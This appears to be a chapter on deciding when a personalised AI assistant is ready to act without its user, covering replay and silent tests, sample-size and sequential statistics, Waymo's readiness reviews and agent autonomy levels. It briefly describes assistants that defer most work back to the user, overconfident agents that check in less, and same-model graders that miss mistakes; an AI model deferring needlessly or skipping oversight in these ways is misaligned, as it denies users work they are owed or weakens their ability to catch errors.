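In a replay, the assistant answers old invitations that it never learned from, and the tester compares its answers with the user's. This harms nobody and covers months of invitations in minutes. The tester should hold back the most recent months for the test, because a random selection would let the assistant learn from events that came after those it is tested on.

The tester also has to use the held-back cases only once. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose settings such as the confidence threshold on one set of cases, freeze them, and test the assistant on another. If the assistant fails and the tester changes the settings, the next test needs new cases. A learner that repeatedly checks itself against the same held-back demonstrations to decide when to stop learning doesn't meet this standard.

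Chatrath and colleagues tried their method on 16 AI systems that audited patient records, using 375 cases to choose the settings and 375 for the test. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of all cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to qualify at 76% reliability with human help, GPT-5.4 had to pass 39.2% of its cases to a reviewer, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. These figures assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Each system finished its audit before the decision to hand it over, so the researchers could compare every threshold using one set of saved runs. By contrast, if an assistant hands a decision to the user halfway through arranging a meeting, the user's choice changes the later steps, and the tester has to run the task again.

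Systems that closely match past demonstrations can also differ widely in their results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a robot policy for folding a towel. The later version's average error on held-out demonstrations was only 16% lower, but it folded the towel in 92% of 50 trials, compared with 56% for the earlier one.

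The user's own slips cause the opposite problem. If she slips on 8% of invitations, as in the earlier example, a perfect assistant would have less than a 1% chance of matching 59 of her answers in a row. The tester should therefore show her each disagreement with both answers unlabelled and ask which she prefers. She should also review some of the agreements, in case the assistant has learned her mistakes.

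An assistant built on a language model may answer the same invitation differently each time. Angelidis and colleagues recommend running each case five times and measuring how often all five runs are correct. If nine out of ten runs of a case are correct, five runs picked at random from those ten have only a 50% chance of all being correct. Repeated runs measure consistency, but they don't count as extra cases.

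### Silent runs

In a silent run, the assistant decides on each invitation as it arrives but sends nothing, and the user answers without seeing its choice. This takes her no extra time, since she would have answered the invitations anyway.

Silent runs can expose problems with live data. *The silent trial* describes a clinical model that scored an AUROC of 0.90 on past records but 0.50, no better than guessing, on live ones. Its developers discovered this without harming any patients. After they changed the model, it scored 0.85 in one silent trial and 0.91 in the next. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a smaller drop. Its system ran silently for three months on 884 clinical notes and did worse than on older notes, partly because staff had changed how they wrote them. A calendar assistant might receive a live invitation before the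 organizer has added the client, whereas the old record contains the final attendee list.

The assistant's predictions have to stay hidden until the user has given her own answer. If she saw a prediction first, her answer would no longer be an independent check. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the AI's output, so it could not influence them.

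A silent run can't show how the assistant handles its own mistakes, because only the user's answers reach the calendar. It also can't show how colleagues would react, or whether the user would notice an error.

### Suggestions the user approves

When the assistant suggests answers for the user to approve, she starts to save time, and the test shows how much correcting it needs. But an approval doesn't always mean that she agrees. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, and she reads half of its suggestions carefully and accepts the rest out of habit. She then approves 95% of them. If she reads only a fifth carefully, she approves 98%, even though the assistant is no more accurate.

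The tester can correct for this by hiding a random fifth of the suggestions until the user has given her own answer. If she approves 97% of the visible suggestions but agrees with only 90% of the hidden ones, habit probably accounts for some of the difference, though some may be real help, such as a suggestion that reminded her of a clash. The declared error rate should come from the hidden cases.

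With her consent, the tester could also plant a few wrong suggestions that the software would never send. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors and rejects 6 of 200 real suggestions, the assistant probably made about ten real mistakes, an error rate of 5% instead of 3%. This estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones. Many are harder to spot because people can check only what the agent shows them, a limit Angelidis and colleagues warn about.

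### Trial periods with reversible actions

In a trial period, the assistant acts on its own, but only where the user can undo the result. It might mark acceptances as tentative, hold each reply for an hour before sending it, and leave all refusals to the user. The trial shows what happens after the assistant acts, including how it handles a colleague's reply to a time it proposed. Some effects may remain after an action is undone, such as a train ticket the colleague has already booked.

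*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. For example, our user might end the trial at the fourth mistake in the first 40 answers. This rule would stop an assistant with a 3% error rate about 3% of the time and one with a 15% error rate about 87% of the time. An assistant with an 8% error rate would still complete the trial about 60% of the time, so the rule limits damage, but completing the trial doesn't establish 95% reliability.

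The trial also counts only the mistakes somebody notices, so the user still needs to answer a random sample of invitations without seeing the assistant's answers.

### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose the declaration promises at least 95% reliability and the test allows no mistakes. An assistant that is right exactly 95% of the time gets all n independent decisions right with probability 0.95^n. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 correct decisions with no mistakes support 95% reliability at 95% confidence. Supporting 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 299 correct decisions, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.

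Each mistake makes the test longer. The last column shows how often a good assistant would pass.

| Mistakes allowed | Decisions for 95% reliability | Decisions for 99% reliability | Chance that an assistant right 99% of the time passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | 96% |

At 40 invitations a month, the test that allows no mistakes takes six weeks, but it fails nearly half of the assistants that are right 99% of the time. The test that allows four mistakes avoids most of these unfair failures but takes four and a half months. The tester has to choose the row before the test starts.

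A test can be shorter if it requires less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned policies in simulation, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. It adds that the required number of runs grows rapidly as the actual failure rate approaches the limit. If our user's assistant makes 4 mistakes in every 100 decisions, showing that it makes fewer than 5 takes more than 1,300 decisions, or almost three years.

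These numbers assume independent decisions. If the assistant misunderstands one colleague, it may get all of that person's invitations wrong. Suppose the test has 120 invitations, ten from each of 12 colleagues, and results for the same colleague have a correlation of 0.2. The test then provides only as much information as 120 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 43, independent decisions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that handle unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of trials. If the declaration covers new colleagues, the tester should likewise count colleagues.

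### Checking after every decision

An impatient tester might keep going until the assistant gets 59 decisions right in a row. If it is right with probability p each time, the average wait for n correct decisions in a row is

(1 − p^n) ÷ [(1 − p) × p^n]

With p at 0.95 and n at 59, this is about 390 decisions, or just under ten months. Such an assistant should pass the 59-decision test less than 5% of the time, but it will always pass eventually if the wait is open-ended. Even an assistant that is right only 90% of the time will pass after about 5,000 decisions on average. A vendor that replays old cases could run through that many in a day.

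A tester who can stop at any time may pass unready assistants too often, even if she counts every mistake. Suppose she checks the record after every decision and declares a pass as soon as it would satisfy any fixed test, such as no mistakes in 59 decisions or at most one in 93. An assistant that is right exactly 95% of the time then has about a 12% chance of passing within 181 decisions, more than twice the 5% she intended.

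Snyder and colleagues found the same problem with robots. When they took a standard test designed for a fixed number of trials and reran it as results came in, it too often indicated that one policy was better when neither was. Adding trials because the first batch was inconclusive has the same effect.

### A test that allows repeated checks

A sequential test lets the tester look after every decision without increasing the chance of a false pass. The version here comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and measures how much better a claim of 99% reliability explains the results than a claim of 95%:

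- A correct decision multiplies the score by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.042.
- A mistake multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2.
- The assistant passes if the score reaches 20.

If the assistant is right exactly 95% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2, which is 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however long they play. The chance of a false pass is therefore at most 5%, and it is lower for a worse assistant.

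Suppose the assistant answers the first 30 invitations correctly, which raises the score to 3.4, and gets the next one wrong, which lowers it to 0.69. If it makes no more mistakes, it passes at invitation 113. Without the mistake, it would have passed at invitation 73. The fixed test needs 93 decisions with one mistake and 59 with none, so being able to check every day adds 20 decisions in the first case and 14 in the second.

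The test can also end early in failure. If the tester rejects the claim when the score falls below 0.05, an assistant that is right 99% of the time has at most a 5% chance of failing. Two mistakes in the first seven invitations would be enough to reject the claim.

The tester chooses the 99% in advance. Without the lower limit, an assistant that is right 99% of the time passes after about 120 decisions on average, but one that is right 97% of the time has only about an even chance of ever passing. If the tester chose 97% instead, that assistant would eventually pass, after about 610 decisions on average.

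*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the same principle to groups of AI agents and proves that its certificate stays valid no matter when the tester stops. In the paper's experiments, the rate of false certificates never exceeded 4.71%, against a limit of 5%.

The assistant should stay unchanged during the test. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) warns that a test calibrated on one version of a model is no longer valid once the model learns more. A vendor can freeze one copy for the test while another keeps learning, but the result applies only to the frozen copy.

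### Trial counts for learned robot policies

Researchers who teach robots by demonstration work with similarly small samples, because somebody must reset the scene after every trial. Snyder and colleagues say 10 to 60 trials are typical. Even 60 trials without a failure barely support a claim of 95% reliability. Das and colleagues, for instance, carried out 32 of their planned movements on a real robot, and none exceeded the limits of its joints. This supports a failure rate below about 9%, but only for plans that had already worked in simulation.

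The sequential test that Snyder and colleagues designed compares two policies. They applied it to recorded trials to see when it would have reached a decision:

| Task | Success rates compared | Trials of each policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Fold a towel, earlier or later version | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket, in simulation | 40% and 56% | 131 |
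| Stack cubes, in simulation | 0% and 3% | 225 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, two models | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |

Large differences show up within a few dozen trials, but Snyder and colleagues estimate that the carrot task would have needed a limit of about 500 trials per policy. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly warns that a difference between 60% and 70% in a 20-trial comparison may be chance. A standard fixed-size test needs about 356 trials of each policy to detect that difference reliably.

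Partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sequential test that scores how much of a task the robot completes. On five real-robot tasks, the test needed 286 trials in total, compared with 376 for the best sequential test of success or failure and 500 for the fixed plan. The test is useful for deciding whether an update has improved an assistant. It is less suitable for declaring readiness, because an assistant that arranges every meeting but never books the room would get a high score.

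### Rare and costly cases

A random sample may contain none of the cases the user worries about most. If one invitation in 200 comes from a lawyer, a test of 59 decisions has a 74% chance of including none from lawyers.

Weighting mistakes by severity helps when the sample contains some serious ones. Suppose the assistant makes 18 mistakes on 600 invitations, an error rate of 3%. Twelve concern status meetings and waste 5 minutes each, five concern colleagues and waste 20 minutes each, and one offends a client and wastes 500 minutes. The total is 660 minutes, more than the 600 minutes the user would have spent answering all the invitations herself. If 30 of the 600 came from clients and she had answered those herself, the total would have been 190 minutes, including the 30 minutes she spent answering them.

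A weighted total is unreliable when it depends on one event. The total here would have been 160 minutes with no client mistakes and 1,160 with two. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, therefore set a separate limit for each level of severity, dividing the tolerable rate of harm by how often the situation occurs. If our user will tolerate one wrong refusal of a client in two years and gets 48 client invitations in that time, the limit is 1 in 48. Showing with 95% confidence that the AI meets this limit would require 143 client invitations without a wrong refusal, which would take six years.

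Myers and Saigol also have rules where a single violation means failure. But a clean record doesn't prove that a system is safe. If the limit is one severe crash in 10 million tests, a system exactly at that limit has a 37% chance of completing 10 million tests without one. It would take about 30 million clean tests to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below the limit.

The tester can write the missing cases instead of waiting for them to occur. Pairs of invitations that differ in one detail are especially useful. If the assistant gives the same answer to a Friday meeting with and without a client, it probably ignores the attendee list. The tester should also include cases where the assistant should ask a question, such as an invitation with no date. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a test system for robots, concentrates on the boundary where a policy succeeds about half the time, since easy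 cases reveal little.

Results from difficult cases need to be weighted by how common those cases are when calculating an overall error rate. Suppose the assistant gets 1 of 60 ordinary invitations and 6 of 60 client invitations wrong, and clients send 5% of her real invitations. The estimated overall error rate is 0.95 × 1/60 + 0.05 × 6/60, or about 2%, although the assistant got almost 6% of the test cases wrong. A tester who finds a mistake will also want to try similar cases straight away. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives a sequential method for doing this without increasing the rate of false conclusions.

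Invented cases cover only the problems somebody thought of, and the user may answer them less carefully than real ones. If the evidence about clients remains too weak, the declaration should exclude client invitations. The tester then has to check that the exclusion works, for example when a client writes from a private address. If the assistant recognizes 95% of client invitations, it will still answer one in 20 of them.

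### Who should hold the test cases

A vendor that earns more when assistants pass shouldn't be the only one to choose the cases, run the test and report the result. This arrangement can be common in medical AI. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and only 27% reported which version of the model they had tested. Seven products had no published peer-reviewed evidence.

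Even honest testing can mislead if the vendor publishes only the passes. If the vendor tests 20 versions that are each right 95% of the time, and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes the 59-decision test. Keeping the overall chance of a false pass below 5% would require each version to make 117 correct decisions in a row. The vendor should therefore publish every attempt.

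The grader also has to be independent of the assistant. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly. A grader that uses the same model as the assistant would therefore probably miss many of the assistant's mistakes.

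Myers and Saigol describe a shared database of driving scenarios that regulators could use to approve vehicles. A similar public set could cover problems common to all calendars, such as time zones and missing dates, although vendors could train on it. It couldn't contain the right answers for our user, because those are private and specific to her. She or her employer should keep a set of her recent invitations and answers where the vendor can't access them, and an outside tester could run a frozen version of the assistant on them. The tester could then publish the version, the operating conditions, the number of cases and the mistakes of each kind, without publishing the invitations.

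## How cars take over driving by stages

Readiness declarations are more formal in automated driving than in office software. Companies state the conditions in which a system can drive alone, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. A regulator can also withdraw permission for one kind of road while keeping it for others.

### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering standards organization, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), a description of the company's Level 3 system, reproduces the standard's summary. The main difference between Levels 2, 3 and 4 is who watches the road:

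| Level | Who watches the road | What happens when the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver steers or brakes at once |
| 3 | The car, under limited conditions | The car asks the driver to take over, and she must be ready to |
| 4 | The car, under limited conditions | The car reaches a safe state without anyone taking over |

The level doesn't measure how well a car drives. Some Level 2 systems steer at 130 km/h on any motorway, while a Level 3 system may work only in traffic jams.

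The limited conditions, called the system's operational design domain, cover the roads, speeds, traffic, weather and light it is designed for. They correspond to the operating conditions in a readiness declaration. A Level 2 system never declares itself ready, because the driver always supervises it. A Level 3 car makes a temporary declaration each time it offers to drive. A robotaxi company decides that its Level 4 car is ready before any passenger gets in.

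### Handing over the wheel and taking it back

Mercedes-Benz has offered Drive Pilot in Germany since May 2022. It keeps the car in its lane and follows the vehicle in front. Part of the company's description predates the launch, but the owner's manual from Mercedes-Benz, for a version that works at up to 60 km/h, sets out much the same sequence:

1. The car checks the conditions. It must be on an approved stretch of motorway, and it confirms its position both by satellite and by comparing signs, poles and guardrails with a detailed map. It also needs a suitable vehicle to follow. Darkness, rain, cold, roadworks, a tunnel ahead, a dirty sensor or a roof rack can each rule the system out.
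2. If all is well, lamps on the steering wheel turn white to show that the system is available.
3. The driver switches it on. The lamps flash turquoise while the car adjusts its distance and moves to the centre of the lane.
4. The lamps turn steady turquoise and the car drives. The driver may write emails or watch a film, but she may not sleep or leave her seat, and a camera monitors whether she could take over.
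5. The lamps turn yellow when the approved stretch will soon end. They flash red when she has to take over, and the car interrupts the film and tells her why.
6. She has ten seconds to respond, according to Good Morning America, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. If she doesn't respond, it brakes to a standstill in its lane with the hazard lights on, calls for help and unlocks the doors.

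The driver can also take over at any time by steering, braking or accelerating, which returns responsibility for the car to her. Mercedes designed the system to ignore accidental knocks, but according to the manual, moving the wheel by accident can still switch it off.

The car can give a ten-second warning only if it detects early enough that the conditions it can drive in are about to end. In ten seconds it travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 264 metres at 95 km/h, a speed that Mercedes's system later reached in Germany. A map can show the end of an approved stretch that far ahead, but it can't predict a van swerving into the lane. In an emergency, the Mercedes therefore brakes or steers around the danger itself, even after it has asked the driver to take over.

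A founding director of the Institute of Transportation Studies at the University of California, Davis, told Good Morning America that he was sceptical of letting American drivers use Level 3 cars, because "a lot can happen in 10 seconds." Emergency braking partly addresses this objection, but it helps less if the driver looks up from a film and grabs the wheel before she understands the traffic, because the car then stops driving for her.

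When a question times out, Drive Pilot stops the car, whereas the early Electric Elves agents carried on with their best guess. Stopping is riskier for a car than for an office assistant because a car standing in a motorway lane endangers others.

Mercedes also had to keep drivers from confusing Drive Pilot with its Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise, so Drive Pilot shows turquoise lights and the Level 2 system shows green ones. A calendar assistant needs to distinguish just as clearly between "I suggest this answer" and "I have sent this answer".

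### Why Mercedes and BMW stepped back

In the United States, Mercedes's Drive Pilot worked only in heavy traffic, in daylight, below 40 mph and on certain freeways in California and Nevada. *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S* (Jones, 2024) reports that Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year, and that California had recorded one sale by April 2024, about four months after sales began. Buyers also had to pay for the hardware, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. A commuter who spent ten minutes in suitable traffic on each of 220 working days would gain about 37 hours a year to do something else, at a cost of about $68 an hour, excluding the hardware.

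Both German companies scaled back their Level 3 plans in 2026. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the updated S-Class would instead have a more advanced Level 2 system in the US while engineers worked on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, according to S&P Global. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that there wasn't enough demand to make the system profitable.

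Besides the narrow conditions, S&P Global blames expensive sensors, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability for what the car does while a Level 3 system is driving. The narrow conditions made these problems worse, because customers had to pay for equipment they could seldom use. BMW's newer Level 2 system allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the price, although the driver has to keep watching. Many customers apparently find supervised help on most of a journey more useful than full relief on a small part of it.

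S&P Global reports that other carmakers, from China to North America, still intend to build Level 3 systems, while Ford and GM are extending hands-free Level 2 driving to more models.

A trustworthy declaration can therefore be worth little to the user. An assistant that is ready only for the weekly team meeting saves our user about four minutes a month. Narrow conditions also slow testing, because fewer cases qualify. At four team meetings a month, the test of 59 correct decisions would take almost 15 months instead of six weeks. She would probably be better off with an assistant that suggests answers to everything but leaves her to send them.

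### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, runs a Level 4 service, so it can't rely on a passenger to take the wheel. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company expanded to a new place or new conditions at the time. First, people drove the cars. Then the software drove with a trained operator ready to take over. Driverless trips came last, starting with a small area and few trips. By September 2020 the cars had driven over 20 million miles under software control, and 74,000 of those miles, less than 0.4%, were driverless.

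When an operator intervenes, for example by braking, nobody sees whether the software would have crashed. Waymo therefore simulated what would have happened otherwise, using a model of how other people on the road would have reacted. This gives an estimated crash rate for the software alone, though the estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the model is.

Waymo also had to choose a standard for comparison, and Webb and colleagues settled on the behaviour of a normally safe driver, adjusted for the kind of road. They rejected an ordinary driving test as too easy, because it doesn't cover near-crashes or equipment failures. They also rejected a comparison with drunk or distracted drivers, because any working system would outperform them.

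Each decision applied to one version of the system, one type of vehicle, one use and one set of conditions. A new software version or a large expansion of the conditions required another decision. A car approved for residential streets with a 25 mph limit could need a separate analysis before it drove on faster roads.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, published the twelve criteria that Waymo uses for these decisions:

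| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | What could go wrong in the equipment, the driving or the running of the fleet, and how bad it would be |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How well the car avoids crashes that other road users set up, compared with a reference driver |
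| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows down or gets stranded when it shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | How reliably it obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How it performs where serious injury is likely, and how often staff discover new situations of this kind |
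| Conservative severity estimates | The worst harm that each known bug could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether staff review and resolve the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can find new dangers on the road and suspend the service if necessary |

Several of these criteria have counterparts in office work. "Impeded progress" identifies a car that avoids crashes by stopping whenever it is unsure, much as counting deferrals identifies an assistant that hands back most of its work. The criterion for bugs matters when the test sample is small, because testers use it to judge a minor incident by what it could have led to. If an assistant wrongly moves a client's meeting and the client doesn't mind, the tester should still count it as a serious mistake.

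In Waymo's approval process, each testing method has an owner who proposes targets and reports the results. A committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board decides. Waymo sets the targets before the evaluation starts, so nobody can lower them after seeing the results. It usually uses new criteria for information only before making them part of the formal review.

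The board can approve a release with limits. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide those miles among cities. A cap limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. It would also suit an assistant whose error rate is probably 3% but could be as high as 15%. If the assistant may send only ten answers a week, the user should expect at most 1.5 wrong answers a week on average while she collects more evidence.

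Favarò and colleagues don't give the numerical targets, and they say that meeting the twelve criteria isn't enough without the company's wider safety processes. The final judgement is also qualitative. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. They argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. That is reasonable, but it means an outsider can't check the board's decision by repeating a calculation.

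### Safety cases and the 2026 UN rules

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. For the calendar assistant, the main claim might be that it gets no more than 5 in 100 internal invitations wrong. That claim depends on smaller ones, such as that the test invitations resemble future ones and that the assistant recognizes clients. A reviewer looks for flaws in each claim, perhaps by pointing out that some clients write from private addresses. The argument makes clear which evidence the declaration depends on, which is hard to see in a list of test results.

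For each of the twelve criteria, a branch of Waymo's safety case argues that the criterion is sensible and that the company's method can determine whether a release meets it. The people who write the safety case are separate from those who develop and run the methods, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. They all work for Waymo, though, so this separation protects against wishful thinking more than against commercial pressure.

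Government rules can add an outside check. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, which is the company's procedures for handling risk throughout the product's life. It must demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The car must record safety data, and the manufacturer must monitor and report its performance on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the proposed texts, also lists a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

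Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the new rules. National rules will still differ. China's representative said that her country's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. The terms "competent human" and "unreasonable risk" also need interpretation. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2025 that industry and regulators would have to agree on what to measure before they could set minimum benchmarks.

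Auditing a company's procedures is useful when its product changes often, because an audit can establish whether the company tests every software version properly. An approval based on one set of tests goes out of date with the next version. But an audit is weaker evidence about any particular version, so the rules also require proof of performance and monitoring after release.

### California withdraws permission for freeways

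Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 six days earlier. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

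Waymo had already paused its freeway rides and made changes after similar incidents in May, then gradually resumed the rides from late July. The department said that cars kept entering construction areas despite those changes. To return to freeways this time, the company must provide enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). General mileage wouldn't be enough evidence, since most freeway miles contain no construction crew.

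The ban covered only freeways, and Waymo continued its service on ordinary streets, which provided more than half a million rides a week. The company then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo kept testing with specialists behind the wheel, so the freeway software in effect went back one stage.

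Waymo's overall record is good. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which used other data and a different measure, also found a lower crash rate. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

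This record is compatible with the regulator's decision because it combines driving on many kinds of road. The Institute found crash rates 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Crash rates also leave out incidents in which a car drives among construction workers without hitting anyone, so monitoring has to count near misses too. The software also keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove.

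### What an assistant taught by one person can borrow

The vendor of a calendar assistant could adopt much of this practice at little expense. It could publish the conditions that a declaration of readiness covers, set the pass mark before testing, and withdraw permission for client meetings while keeping it for internal ones. It could also require evidence about client meetings before restoring that permission, even if the assistant's average performance has been good since.

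Collecting the evidence is much harder with one user. All of Waymo's cars use the same driving software, so each car's experience counts as evidence for the whole fleet. At half a million rides a week, Waymo completes 600 rides in about 12 minutes, while our user takes 15 months to receive 600 invitations. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 4,000 years to cover the 50 million miles in the Institute's study. But a flaw in shared software can appear in many cars at once, as when three cars entered the same construction closure. An assistant's mistake about one person's habits harms fewer people, but no other user's complaint will reveal it.

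Software updates make the shortage of data worse. Waymo reviews each new version before release and can supplement its tests with relevant data from earlier versions. Our user would need four and a half months to finish the test that allows four mistakes, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. A practical compromise is to run the old and new versions on her past invitations and show her only the answers that differ. If they disagree on 6 of 200, she checks six answers instead of 200. This method misses mistakes that both versions make.

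Automated cars and personalized assistants also have to meet different standards. Regulators can require every car to drive like a competent human, because everyone on the road has an interest in the same safe behaviour. Drive Pilot doesn't let its driver choose the speed or following distance while it is active. Most of a calendar assistant's job depends on its user's preferences, so it has to learn them, and no common standard can cover them.

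## How software agents gain and lose freedom to act

The developer and the user, not a regulator, decide when an AI office assistant may send email in the user's name, usually through a menu of permissions. Since 2025, researchers have proposed ways to describe these permissions, to learn them from the user's behaviour and to revoke them when the assistant gets worse.

### Five roles for the user

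The driving levels depend on who watches the road. Feng and colleagues similarly define five levels of autonomy for software agents by the part the user plays. The right-hand column applies them to the calendar assistant:

| Level | User's role | What happens to her invitations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She answers them, and the assistant looks things up when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the assistant divide the work, and she can take over any of it |
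| 3 | Consultant | The assistant does the work but regularly asks for her preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant contacts her only if it gets stuck or needs her to sign off on something important |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant answers everything, and she can read a log or switch it off |

The sample declaration given earlier would put our user at Level 4, because the assistant would send acceptances alone but show her every refusal.

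A developer can build the same assistant for any of these levels. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a research agent whose model, tools and assignment stay fixed. At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two then share the work. At Level 5, it delivers a finished report. The levels differ in when the software stops and which controls the user has. Other scales, which Lassiter and Bent compare in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), rank agents by what they can do. Users who take a high level as a sign of quality could therefore misread Feng and colleagues' scale, on which a poor assistant can also run at Level 5. It can also make sense to keep a capable agent at a low level, for instance if the user wants to practise the skill herself.

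Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the choice public. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent never exceeds a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own private tests and certify that level as the maximum for one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. A change to any of these would require a renewal, which could be quick for a minor update. Our user would learn from a Level 4 certificate that the assistant brings certain decisions to her, but not how often its other decisions are wrong, so she would still need a readiness declaration.

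Their method for finding an agent's level is less clearly separate from ability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a target success rate, a tester gives it approvals, then advice, then more help, until it reaches the target. An agent that never asks for anything and often fails would therefore not qualify for Level 5, even though its user can only observe. The result is more useful as a measure of the least supervision the agent needs, which a readiness declaration could report.

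### Hedwig's rules for checking in

Most people want close control over some actions and hardly any over others. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from one developer which actions that developer wants to control closely. The researchers first surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. Even so, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

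Hedwig handles each action the agent proposes as follows:

1. It checks the developer's strict rules, such as never writing to a particular folder. Ordinary program code enforces these, whatever the language model wants to do.
2. It describes the action by 13 features, including the size of the change, its possible reach, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions.
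3. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical model, combines the features into a score between 0 and 1.
4. In the published demonstration, an action above 0.90 goes ahead silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90 it goes ahead with a note for later inspection, and below 0.20 it waits for the developer.
5. Her decision then adjusts the weights of the features.

If a user approves five changes to a minor file, Hedwig becomes less likely to check in about that file, while three refusals on a sensitive file make it more likely to check in there. Hedwig also saves the user's corrections as short notes and gives the relevant ones to the language model with the next task. The user can inspect what Hedwig has learned and withdraw trust in one area without erasing the rest.

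The lower threshold is surprisingly permissive. If the score is a fair estimate of the chance that the developer would approve, an action with a one-in-four chance goes ahead. By the earlier formula for acting or asking, a threshold of 0.20 makes sense only if a wrong action wastes no more than 1.25 times as much of her time as a question. That may be true of an edit she can undo in seconds, but Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether an action is reversible. One of the 13 features is the language model's stated confidence, and training increased its weight for all three simulated developers, so an overconfident model would check in less often.

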